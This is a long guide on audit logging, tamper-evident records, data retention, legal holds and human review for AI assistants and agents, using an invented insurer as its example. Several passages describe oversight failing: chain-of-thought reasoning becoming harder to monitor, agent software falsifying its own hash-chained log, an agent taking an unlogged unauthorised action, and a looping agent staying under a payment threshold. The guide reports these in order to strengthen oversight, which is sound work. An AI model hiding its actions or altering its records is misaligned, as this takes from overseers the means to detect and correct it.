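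The estimate depends heavily on the size of a span. Eight kilobytes hold about 1,300 words of English, enough for a letter, but a policy booklet of 25,000 words takes up about 150 KB. The booklet could appear in full in four of the twelve spans: the tool result, the retrieval, and the prompts of the two later model calls. That would add 600 KB per letter, or 6 GB a month. The insurer can avoid most of this by storing each edition of the booklet once and logging only the edition's ID and the passages that went into the prompt.

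Long-running agents produce much larger logs because the application usually resends the whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds *k* kilobytes to the history, the prompts for a task with *n* steps total *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes. At 8 KB a step, a 200-step task produces about 161 MB of prompts. Logging only what is new at each step would take 1.6 MB.

For office drafting, disk space is rarely a good reason to leave content out of the log. Privacy is a better reason, because a log of an insurer's claim letters, for example, is a second copy of customers' addresses, bank details and sometimes medical histories. The insurer has to protect that copy, answer for it under data protection law and eventually delete it.

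### Why a rerun cannot replace a stored output

Saving only the prompt does not record what the customer received, because running the prompt again may produce a different output.

Chance is one cause, because the same prompt can give different answers even at a temperature of zero, as the drift figures above showed. Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a single rerun has a 90% chance of producing a correct letter and making the complaint look mistaken.

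By the time of the complaint, the provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. If somebody at the insurer has removed the old wording from the document store, rerunning the handler's request would retrieve the current policy and produce a correct letter. An investigator who relied on that letter would conclude that the assistant had never made the mistake.

Rerunning an agent can do damage. If the insurer reran its refund agent on a disputed case, the agent might pay the customer a second time. A safe rerun needs a test environment in which the application returns the recorded tool results instead of calling the real payment system, so the log must contain those results.

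Reruns are still useful for testing an explanation. The insurer could run the stored prompt 20 times with last year's wording and 20 times with this year's. If the assistant refuses the claim every time with last year's wording and never with this year's, the wording is very probably the cause. Twenty runs cannot show that the assistant is now safe, because a fault that occurs in 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 20 (0.86²⁰).

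### Recording inside the application or at a gateway

The deployer can collect its log inside the application, where programmers add logging code to each step, or at a gateway, a server through which the organisation sends all its requests to model providers.

A gateway is quick to set up because one team can use it to cover many applications at once. Wang says it can record the model requested, the model that answered, response times, failures, token use and cost. It cannot record work done entirely inside the application, such as local searches and tool calls, or any model call that bypasses it. Wang was writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway and also offers software for running agents, so the company has a product for both sides of this choice. But these limits follow from the gateway's position between applications and models, so readers need not rely on TrueFoundry's word for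 them.

A gateway would record only the three model calls among the twelve spans behind the burst pipe letter. It would not record the automated checks or the release. If it stored the content of the calls, an investigator could read the policy text in the prompts, but perhaps not the name or edition of the file it came from. For the refund agent, the gateway would record the model's request to pay £20 and whatever result the application reported back. Only the application or the payment system could show whether the £20 was paid once, twice or not at all.

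Logging inside the application can cover all twelve spans, but it takes more work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) notes that adding logging code to each new AI framework, and maintaining it as the framework changes, takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

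Programmers' choices also affect what an investigator can find later. Holloran points out that a model span should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries, because otherwise a failed attempt followed by a success looks like one fast call. But if the refund agent's application retries a payment after a timeout, each attempt needs its own span, since the first may have gone through.

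The deployer cannot add logging code to software it buys, so it depends on what the supplier exports. These exports vary even among well-known coding assistants. *Inside the LLM Call* reports that VS Code Copilot emits full traces, while OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code's support for traces was still in beta.

Logging at the gateway is probably enough for a tier 1 tool such as the insurer's internal search, provided that someone can look up which documents it returned. The letters and refunds also need logging in the application. If the application passes its trace number to the gateway, the insurer can join the two logs and check them against each other. A model call at the gateway with no matching application trace points to faulty logging code or an AI use missing from the inventory. The insurer can also compare the gateway log with the provider's bill. For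 example, 10,000 letters at three model calls each make 30,000 calls. If the gateway recorded 30,000 but the provider charged for 31,500, some calls are bypassing the gateway.

### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Organisations may be tempted to store this text as the explanation of the output, particularly when a customer or a court asks why an insurer refused a claim.

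A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached an answer. The model calculates with large arrays of numbers, and only some of what affects the answer appears in the words it writes. The reasoning can also contain errors, like anything else the model writes. Some providers show customers only a summary of it, or nothing at all.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that improvements in a model's basic training help it reason without writing the steps down. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor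 through their written reasoning, although they describe their measures as imperfect proxies.

The insurer should still store any reasoning the provider supplies, marked as model output, because it can suggest where to look. For the burst pipe letter, the reasoning might include the sentence "The policy does not cover hired equipment." This is a correct reading of the document the model received, but it doesn't show that the document was a year out of date. The investigator would learn that from span 5. If the reasoning mentions checking the customer's payment history but the complete application log has no retrieval or tool call for it, the investigator should assume that the check never took place.

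## Recording who decided what, and keeping the record trustworthy

A complete trace log shows what the insurer's assistant did with the burst pipe claim, but not who allowed it to use that prompt template, on what evidence, or what the handler checked before she released the letter. These facts belong in decision records, which need their own design because logging software can't capture people's reasons unless they write them down.

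### Approvals, waivers and attestations

Ojewale and colleagues propose storing human decisions in the same ordered record as technical events. Their design has three kinds of decision record:

- An *approval* authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout.
- A *risk waiver* permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope. The insurer might use one to keep the letter assistant running for three weeks while its yearly audit is late.
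- An *attestation* states that something is true, for example that the test letters contained no real customers' details.

Each decision record contains the name of the person who decided, the reason, what the decision covers, any limits on it, and references to supporting documents such as a test report.

All entries, human or technical, share the same core fields: an event ID, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, IDs for the model, dataset and deployment, details, two fingerprints that link the entry to the one before it, and an optional signature. The shared IDs let an investigator find every entry for one deployment and see whether a change came before or after its approval. A program can also list deployments that have no approval and waivers that have expired.

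The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code in the training, release and serving software produce the technical entries, and people add decisions through a form. The store layer keeps everything in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The use layer gives auditors tools to verify, filter and export entries.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source version in Python, which prompts the user for the owner, reason and scope of each decision and saves all entries to one text file. Their work is a design and a proof of concept. They did not test in the field whether an audit trail improves accountability, and they leave any effect on people's behaviour to future research.

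### Two decision records from the insurer

The table shows two invented records. The head of claims approves a new prompt template, and two weeks later the handler releases the burst pipe letter.

| Field | Approval of a template | Release of a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | D-20418 | D-25102 |
| Time | 7 September 2026, 16:20 | 21 September 2026, 11:32 |
| Actor | Head of claims, 0052 | Handler 0417 |
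| Decision | Approve refusal letter template, version 18 | Release the letter as drafted |
| Applies to | Letter assistant 3.2, home policies | Trace number 7f3a; fingerprint of the letter's text |
| Reason | "Version 17 left out the appeals address in 9 of 200 test letters. Version 18 included it in all 200." | "Policy excludes hire of drying equipment. Checked clause 14 against the 2025 wording." |
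| Limits | Model version of 2 July 2026 only; retest if the provider changes it | This letter only |
| Evidence | Test report T-118 | Claim file; home policy wording, 2025 edition |

An investigator who compares these records with the trace log will find that the handler checked the clause against the 2025 wording, but the customer has the 2026 policy. The log also shows that the 14 September version of the model wrote the letter, and the template's approval did not cover that version. The change of model did not cause this wrong refusal, but nobody had tested the template with that version.

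A simpler approval screen would record only a name, a time and a tick beside "I have reviewed this letter". From that, an investigator could not tell whether the handler had misread the right policy, read the wrong one or approved the letter by reflex. A handler who misread the policy might need training, whereas one who read the wrong policy needs a screen that shows the right one beside the draft.

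If handlers spent 30 seconds writing a reason for each letter, though, 10,000 letters a month would take them 83 hours, and busy handlers would probably start pasting in the same sentence. The insurer could require a written reason only for refusals. For the rest, it could ask only which edition of the policy the handler checked, and software could compare the answer with the policy's start date before releasing the letter.

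The release record includes a fingerprint of the text so that the approval covers only that text. If somebody edits the letter between approval and posting, the fingerprints will not match. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented case that shows why an approval needs this link. A firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the separate server that issues permissions had no approval for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows somebody using the account clicked a button, but not that the firm authorised the email.

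### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A decision record is weak evidence if someone can quietly rewrite it after a complaint. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces fingerprints of 64 characters. A toy version, which is easier to check by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last four digits. The chain starts from a fixed value of 1000.

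| Entry (invented) | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Head of claims approves template 18 | 1000 × 7 + 18 = 7,018 | 7018 |
| 2. Handler 417 releases the letter | 7018 × 7 + 417 = 49,543 | 9543 |
| 3. Manager 52 suspends the template | 9543 × 7 + 52 = 66,853 | 6853 |

Suppose somebody wants to shift the blame for the letter from handler 417 to handler 388:

1. The culprit changes 417 to 388 in entry 2. An auditor recalculates 7018 × 7 + 388 = 49,514 and gets 9514, but the stored fingerprint is 9543.
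2. The culprit replaces the stored fingerprint with 9514. Entry 2 now passes, but entry 3 fails, because 9514 × 7 + 52 = 66,650 gives 6650 instead of 6853.
3. The culprit changes the last fingerprint to 6650. No entries follow, so the whole chain passes.

An auditor can no longer detect the edit from the chain alone. They would notice it at once if they had an anchor, which is a copy of the original last fingerprint (here 6853) saved beforehand where the culprit could not reach it.

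With the toy function, a handler number of 10417 would give the same four digits as 417, so the culprit could substitute it without breaking anything. With SHA-256, finding a substitute text with the same fingerprint should be infeasible.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises AI agents' actions and numbers each entry in its record in sequence. Its checking program can then report whether the first break in the chain comes from a missing number, a wrong link to the previous entry or altered contents.

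### What an intact chain does not prove

Without an anchor, an intact chain rules out neither a complete rewrite, as step 3 shows, nor the deletion of the latest entries. If somebody deletes entry 3, the remaining chain ends at 9543 and passes every check. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' work in genetics, explains that cutting the end off a valid chain always leaves a shorter valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor also has an anchor.

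*BioFirewall* lets the auditor compare the log with a separately stored copy of its last fingerprint and entry count. It also lets the software mix a secret key into the fingerprint calculation, which stops someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key. An administrator who controls both the log and the key could still rewrite everything.

Until the chain is next anchored, someone could alter or remove recent entries without detection. The insurer releases 10,000 letters a month over about 176 working hours, or roughly 57 an hour. If it anchors the chain hourly, up to an hour's entries are exposed at any time.

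A chain also does not show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the handler selects "2026 edition" without opening the policy, the chain will preserve her false answer. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the software that runs a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the software's record and then made the software falsify it. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

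A chain also doesn't reveal actions that nobody recorded. In another part of Zhao's invented case, the agent's signed, chained log contains three emails and passes every check, but the firm's mail server shows four. Zhao proves this limit in general by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent took only the logged actions, which were all authorised. In the other, it also took an unauthorised action and didn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both, so no method of reading that log can establish that every action was authorised. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors agents' logs on a blockchain, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

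Records can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved record was missing tool calls that the model had requested. The software had rejected the replies containing those calls and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records and asked people and language models to spot the altered ones. The majority verdict of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while another flagged 85% and 42%.

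Comparing the record with a second one from a different source worked much better. The researchers kept their own log of the messages between the agent's software and the model. In the test whose rules they had all fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were short programming tasks with planted changes, so the rates may differ for claim letters, but having a second record to compare should still help. The insurer can compare its release records with the posting system's list of letters, and the refund agent's log with the bank's list of payments.

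*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that does not allow an action until it has safely stored a record of it. At the insurer, this would stop refunds whenever the log is down. That is an acceptable drawback for an agent that spends money, though the rule would not affect payments that bypass the system.

### Who may write, read and delete

A second record helps only if the people and software under examination cannot change it. After a failure, the team that runs the assistant has the motive and the skill to alter the log. An agent with broad file access might also overwrite its own log by accident.

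Common agent software does not provide this separation. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. The best three kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it. A deployer therefore has to add the separation itself. The insurer might divide the rights like this:

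| Role (invented) | Write | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter assistant's software | Adds trace entries | Nothing | Nothing |
| Claims handlers | Add release records | Their own records | Nothing |
| Engineers who run the assistant | Add requests for changes | Times, versions and errors; text only for an open incident | Nothing |
| Investigators and internal auditors | Add findings | Everything relevant to a stated case | Nothing |
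| Records team | Adds legal holds and notes of deletions | Dates and categories | Expired content, with a second person's approval |

Nobody in this scheme can edit an entry, so a handler who makes a mistake adds a correction that refers to the original. The system should also record who opens the text of letters and, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest, who exports it.

These rules fail if the assistant's engineers also administer the storage, because an administrator can usually override them. The insurer should put the log in a separate account that another team runs, and internal audit or an outside company should hold the anchors. Some storage services can also block all deletions until a set date. This protects evidence, but is a problem if the law requires the insurer to erase a customer's details before then.

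### How long to keep the records

Keeping records for a long time helps because errors can surface late. The customer with the burst pipe might learn two years later that the insurer paid a neighbour's identical claim. In England, she would generally have six years to sue for breach of contract. If the insurer has already deleted the trace, it cannot find out what went wrong or who else received the same wrong answer.

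Privacy law, however, favours keeping logs for less time. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than their purpose needs, and possible future use is a weak purpose. Shorter retention also limits what a thief could take. Someone who copied the insurer's log would get 60,000 letters if it covered six months and 720,000 if it covered six years. Logs may also end up in court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* describes OpenAI's resistance to an order to hand over 20 million conversations with users' identities removed. In the article, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, responds that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected all that data.

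The log also records how staff work, including how many letters each handler released, how long each draft stayed open and how often the handler agreed with the assistant. Investigators need some of this to tell whether handlers actually reviewed the drafts, but a manager could use the same figures to rank or discipline people. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers. Surveillance could also make the log less reliable, because some handlers will leave drafts open without reading them if they learn that short review times count against them.

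The insurer does not have to choose one period for everything. It can delete the sensitive text early and keep the facts that link letters to versions, documents and decisions:

| Record (invented schedule) | Keep for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and drafts | 13 months | Covers a yearly audit with a month to spare |
| Trace data without text: times, versions, document editions | 6 years | Finds other letters with the same fault |
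| Release records | 6 years | Shows what the handler checked |
| Approvals, waivers and attestations | 6 years after the system retires | Explains why the system ran as it did |
| Review times for each handler | 6 months, then team totals only | Shows whether review is rushed |

Every retention period in this schedule meets the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. The insurer keeps the posted letter in the claim file under its ordinary rules. The trace data remain personal data as long as someone can connect them to a customer's claim, so removing the text reduces the privacy risk but does not eliminate it.

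### Removing content without breaking the chain

Deleting a customer's name from a chained entry would change the entry's fingerprint, and the chain would fail its next check. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by using a fingerprint of the content, rather than the content itself, when it calculates the entry's fingerprint. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry to record the redaction. The old fingerprints still match, so an auditor can verify that the decision took place even though nobody can read the letter.

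A fingerprint can reveal short content. Someone who has the fingerprint of a payment could use a computer to hash all one million amounts from one penny to £10,000 and find the match almost instantly. To prevent this, the software should add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and delete that value along with the content. Deleted text often survives in backups, but if the insurer encrypts each customer's content with a separate key, destroying every copy of the key makes all copies of that customer's text unreadable.

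If a trace refers to a policy booklet without including its text, the reference is useful only while the booklet exists, so the insurer must keep each edition at least as long as the traces that refer to it.

Software can also remove names and account numbers before it stores the text, but it will miss some and may remove a detail that an investigator needs, such as the date a policy began. Masking, which hides personal details from most readers, is safer for evidence because the insurer keeps the encrypted original until its deletion date. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts content by default and lets the operator disclose one event at a time.

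### A legal hold on ChatGPT logs

A legal hold suspends the routine deletion of records that may be evidence in a lawsuit. In US courts, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if no judge has issued an order.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build ChatGPT, and other news publishers joined in. As Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang recounts in her *Order* (2025), she refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would save those chats without a court order. On 13 May she ordered it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

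OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, since it normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the hold covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. It also covered businesses that used OpenAI's API, unless they had an agreement under which OpenAI stored nothing. A business using the API without such an agreement could therefore have deleted its own logs on schedule while OpenAI kept copies of the same prompts.

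At a hearing on 27 May, Judge Wang said the order was "not forever" and the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The court also wanted to know whether deleted chats differed from the ones users kept. *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, a filing in the same litigation, describes a plan to sample both groups and compare how often relevant material appeared. This question matters to any deployer that lets staff delete their own chats, because the remaining log may understate the problems. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

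OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended by agreement as of 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to web domains named by the publishers. In an October update, OpenAI said the saved logs, from April to September 2025, were in a locked store open only to a small legal and security team.

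In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers accused the company of deleting conversation logs and asked for sanctions, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. On 2 November the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide it without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

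Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. If a company can only switch deletion on or off for the whole system, it has to keep everything during a hold. If the burst pipe customer sued the insurer, the hold should cover her letter, its trace, the release record, the template's approval and the records of other letters based on the outdated wording. The records team could find those letters by searching for the 2025 edition and leave all other letters on their normal deletion schedule. The team would also have to keep the encryption keys for the records under hold. A decision record for the hold should give its scope, the lawyer responsible and a review date, so that deletion resumes when the case ends.

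## Placing human review in the workflow

A release record shows what a handler checked on one letter. The insurer also has to decide which outputs a person reviews, and whether the review comes before or after they take effect. These choices largely determine how many hours review takes and how many errors it can stop.

### Six positions for a reviewer

A person can approve every output before it takes effect. This suits work with few outputs where errors would be serious, such as dismissal letters. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), review counts only if a responsible person confirms that the output is correct and appropriate, and is willing to stand behind it. When there are thousands of outputs, reviewers can easily start approving them out of habit. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval step people complete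 as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

When an agent works in many steps, a person can approve its plan before it starts. One approval covers the whole job, and the reviewer can correct a misunderstanding before it causes harm. This approach fails if the agent departs from the plan or the plan is too vague. For example, "Refund the customers affected by the outage" leaves the agent to decide who those customers are.

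An organisation can also require human approval only for selected actions, such as large payments, deletions and emails to outsiders. In one design described by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the workflow pauses, an approval application shows the decision to a reviewer, and the workflow continues or fails depending on the answer. Selective approval suits agents that take a few dangerous actions among many harmless ones. It fails if the list of selected actions omits a dangerous one, or if harm builds up from many small actions. If the insurer required approval for refunds above £40, an agent stuck in a loop could pay one customer £39 fifty times and stay under the £2,000 daily limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore combines fixed checkpoints with reviews that the coordinating software requests during a run, for example when costs accumulate.

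When there are many outputs and few errors, an automated evaluator can select which outputs people review. The evaluator is a program, often another language model, that scores or flags outputs. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) applies this to medication instructions for patients. Reviewers step in when the automated signals cannot guarantee that a text is safe and accessible, and they check its meaning against the source. But any error the evaluator misses goes out without human review.

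Reviewing a sample of outputs after release takes little staff time and suits outputs that the organisation can still correct. Reading a random sample of 200 of the insurer's 10,000 letters would take 10 hours at three minutes each. The sample would contain about four of the month's 200 wrong letters, so the review can reveal a pattern of errors but cannot protect most of the customers who receive wrong letters.

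Finally, a person can watch the system and stop it when something goes wrong, which many writers call human-on-the-loop oversight. This suits slow processes where problems develop visibly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this oversight depends on vigilance, which fades, and that the supervisor needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. Someone watching the refund agent would see about 11 payments an hour, nearly all of them correct, and could step in only after the first wrong payment had gone out.

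A deployer can combine these positions. The insurer might require human approval for every refusal, have staff review any other letters the evaluator flags, and sample the rest.

### What organisations and developers do in practice

Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied how eight organisations, some in regulated settings and some not, oversee generative AI. Their qualitative analysis found three recurring arrangements:

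- *AI recommendation:* the AI produces an output and the end user verifies it.
- *AI-supported work:* people do the core work, and the AI contributes within structured checkpoints.
- *AI-led workflows:* the AI carries out a sequence of steps, while people supervise at certain gates and handle exceptions.

Ozturk and Hartzel link six characteristics of a task to the oversight arrangement that organisations consider workable, and use these links to explain why applying the same oversight to every task fails. They studied eight organisations, which is too few to show how common each arrangement is. Managers can also consider an arrangement workable when it lets many errors through, so a deployer still needs to measure the results.

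MIT CISR, a research centre for information systems, similarly separates predictable, low-risk decisions from ambiguous, consequential ones. At the insurer, a letter acknowledging a claim falls in the first group, and a refusal that depends on the wording of a clause falls in the second.

If an organisation leaves verification to the end user, the result depends on that person's habits. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in which everyone had the same tools, task and instructions, yet 27% of participants handed whole workflows to AI and accepted the output with small edits or none.

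For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All the developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The researchers identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

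The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. The researchers suggest this was because the developers had split the work into small, quick tasks. One developer found that once an agent had gone wrong, redirecting it did not help, so the only fix was to stop it, change the prompt and start again.

Reviewing finished work took more effort, and developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations. They also trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". By contrast, another developer read and approved every line because colleagues needed reliable answers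 about how the code worked.

These shortcuts matter when a deployer decides where to place review. Approving a plan protects little if the same person later treats the plan as evidence of what the agent did. Repeated corrections also add work, because developers felt they had to reread all the code after each fix in case the agent had changed something else. The developers studied were early adopters, mostly at well-funded companies, who gave agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would probably be harder both to supervise live and to review later.

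### The insurer's review queue

The insurer can have people read all 10,000 letters or only those an evaluator flags. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes per letter and catches 60% of the wrong ones. The evaluator flags 80% of the wrong letters (160 of 200) and 5% of the good ones (490 of 9,800).

| Invented monthly figures | Read every letter | Read flagged letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters read | 10,000 | 650 |
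| Reading time | 500 hours | 32.5 hours |
| Wrong letters among them | 200 | 160 |
| Wrong letters stopped | 120 | 96 |
| Wrong letters sent | 80 | 104 |

Flagging saves 467.5 hours but lets through 24 more wrong letters, so full review takes about 19.5 hours for each extra error it stops. At £25 an hour, that costs roughly £490, well below the £1,400 that the customer with the burst pipe lost. Full review can therefore be worthwhile for refusals even if it is wasteful for acknowledgements.

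The table assumes that reviewers work at the same speed and catch the same 60% in both arrangements. The insurer would need to test the 60% rate. A flag might raise it by showing reviewers where to look, or lower it because three out of four flagged letters are fine. The table also leaves out correction time and assumes that the evaluator's and reviewer's misses are independent.

Chohlas-Wood (2026) makes a similar independence assumption in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, which uses a simulation of US food benefits. In the simulation, AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the case file, and 80% of its flags are correct. A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. In the alternative, a statistical model picks risky cases and staff search parts of each case, spending ten minutes on each part with a 50% chance of success.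 Under these assumptions, the statistical approach alone costs about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags. The result depends on AI performance that nobody has yet demonstrated on these cases. Even in the simulation, the AI cannot flag errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

In practice, an evaluator and a reviewer often miss the same errors because they rely on the same documents. The insurer stops a wrong letter only if the evaluator flags it and the reviewer then recognises the error. If the reviewer would have missed all 40 unflagged errors anyway, all 120 errors that the reviewer can catch are in the flagged pile, so the evaluator's misses do not reduce the number of wrong letters stopped.

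| Would the reviewer catch the 40 errors the evaluator misses? | Stopped by reading flagged letters | Stopped by also reading the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 80 | 40 more |
| 60% of them (independent misses) | 96 | 24 more |
| None of them | 120 | 0 more |

With the two rates fixed, shared misses improve the result of flagged review but make the backstop worse. Suppose the insurer also checks a tenth of the 9,350 unflagged letters, which takes about 47 hours. The sample should contain about four wrong letters. Reviewers would find two or three of them if misses were independent, but none if misses were fully shared, and managers might then conclude that the evaluator was missing nothing.

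A new fault that neither check can detect lowers the share of errors stopped. Last year's policy wording produced another 100 wrong letters in one month. If the evaluator and the reviewers both compare letters with that old wording, they miss all 100, and the insurer stops 96 of 300 errors, or 32% instead of 48%. Having people read every letter would stop only 120, or 40%. To catch this fault, at least one of the two checks must use the policy on the customer's own record.

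The hours in the first table also say nothing about waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts as a queue. When tasks arrive at random, the average wait before someone starts on a task is

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, *s* is the average time the team takes per task, and *c* measures how much task times vary (their standard deviation divided by their mean). The first factor is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy, so the wait grows almost fivefold. A few errors that return as long complaints raise *c*, and can lengthen the queue even if the average task has become quicker.

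Three full-time reviewers at the insurer have about 528 hours a month, and reading every letter takes 500. If each of the 120 errors they catch takes 15 minutes to correct, the work totals 530 hours and the backlog never clears. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that the efficient response to such congestion is to check only the riskier drafts and spend less time on each. Deployers can therefore expect busy reviewers to check less, even if nobody tells them to.

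### When editing a draft costs more than writing

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-drafted replies to patient messages. The team at Dartmouth College collected 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies from a rural US hospital system. They used most of these to train models and drew test sets from about 2,000. An automated judge compared the AI drafts with the clinicians' own replies and estimated how much text a clinician would delete or add. The hospital system did not allow the models to draft replies to live messages.

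The best models reduced estimated editing by 25–26%. On a test set of 100 partly synthetic messages, a clinician would have kept only about 20% of the text drafted by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Those drafts covered 43% of the content of the clinician's own reply.

Using another clinician's reply as the draft reduced the estimated editing by only 24%. Since a competent colleague's reply is unlikely to be mostly wrong, much of the remaining editing must reflect personal preference. Rewording to suit preference can take more time than correcting errors. If the insurer's handlers reworded half of the 10,000 drafts, at four minutes each, they would spend 333 hours rewording and 30 hours correcting the 120 errors. The insurer should tell handlers to fix material errors and leave acceptable wording alone.

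Some drafts omitted a necessary question. Without special prompts or training, the smaller models included questions about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians included them in 36% of replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a draft for a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking an acid reflux drug. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug, whereas a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who looks only for false sentences can easily miss an omission like this.

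Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. But he thinks editing three-quarters of a draft may take longer than writing from scratch, and guesses that physicians need to edit less than 30% of a draft for the benefit to be substantial. The researchers have not yet measured editing time, so a deployer has reason to time its own staff before counting on any savings.

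### What a reviewer needs

Commentary on NIST's guidance in *Human Oversight for Generative AI* lists what a person in the loop needs: information, authority, time, competence and organisational support. At the insurer, the most important information is the source material, in this case the customer's current policy. The review screen should fetch the policy separately from the documents the assistant used, or it could repeat the assistant's mistake.

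A reviewer who has the wrong source can't make up for it by spending more time. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the chance that an error survives review falls as the reviewer spends longer, but never below a certain level. The handler could study the burst pipe letter for an hour with last year's wording on the screen and still approve it.

Reviewers who have the right source also need enough time to check the letter against it. If looking up the policy adds two minutes to each letter, the 650 flagged letters take 54 hours to review instead of 32.5. Narrowing the check is often better than rushing it. Chohlas-Wood describes a state where experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check only a household's income and about 7.5 minutes to do a broader review. The insurer could ask handlers to confirm the policy edition, the clause and the amount, and leave spelling to software.

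The expertise a reviewer needs depends on the decision. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks whether the person in the loop should understand the business process or the ways the AI tool fails. An experienced claims handler can judge whether a refusal is correct, but someone deciding whether to switch off the assistant needs to know how it retrieves documents and what else depends on it.

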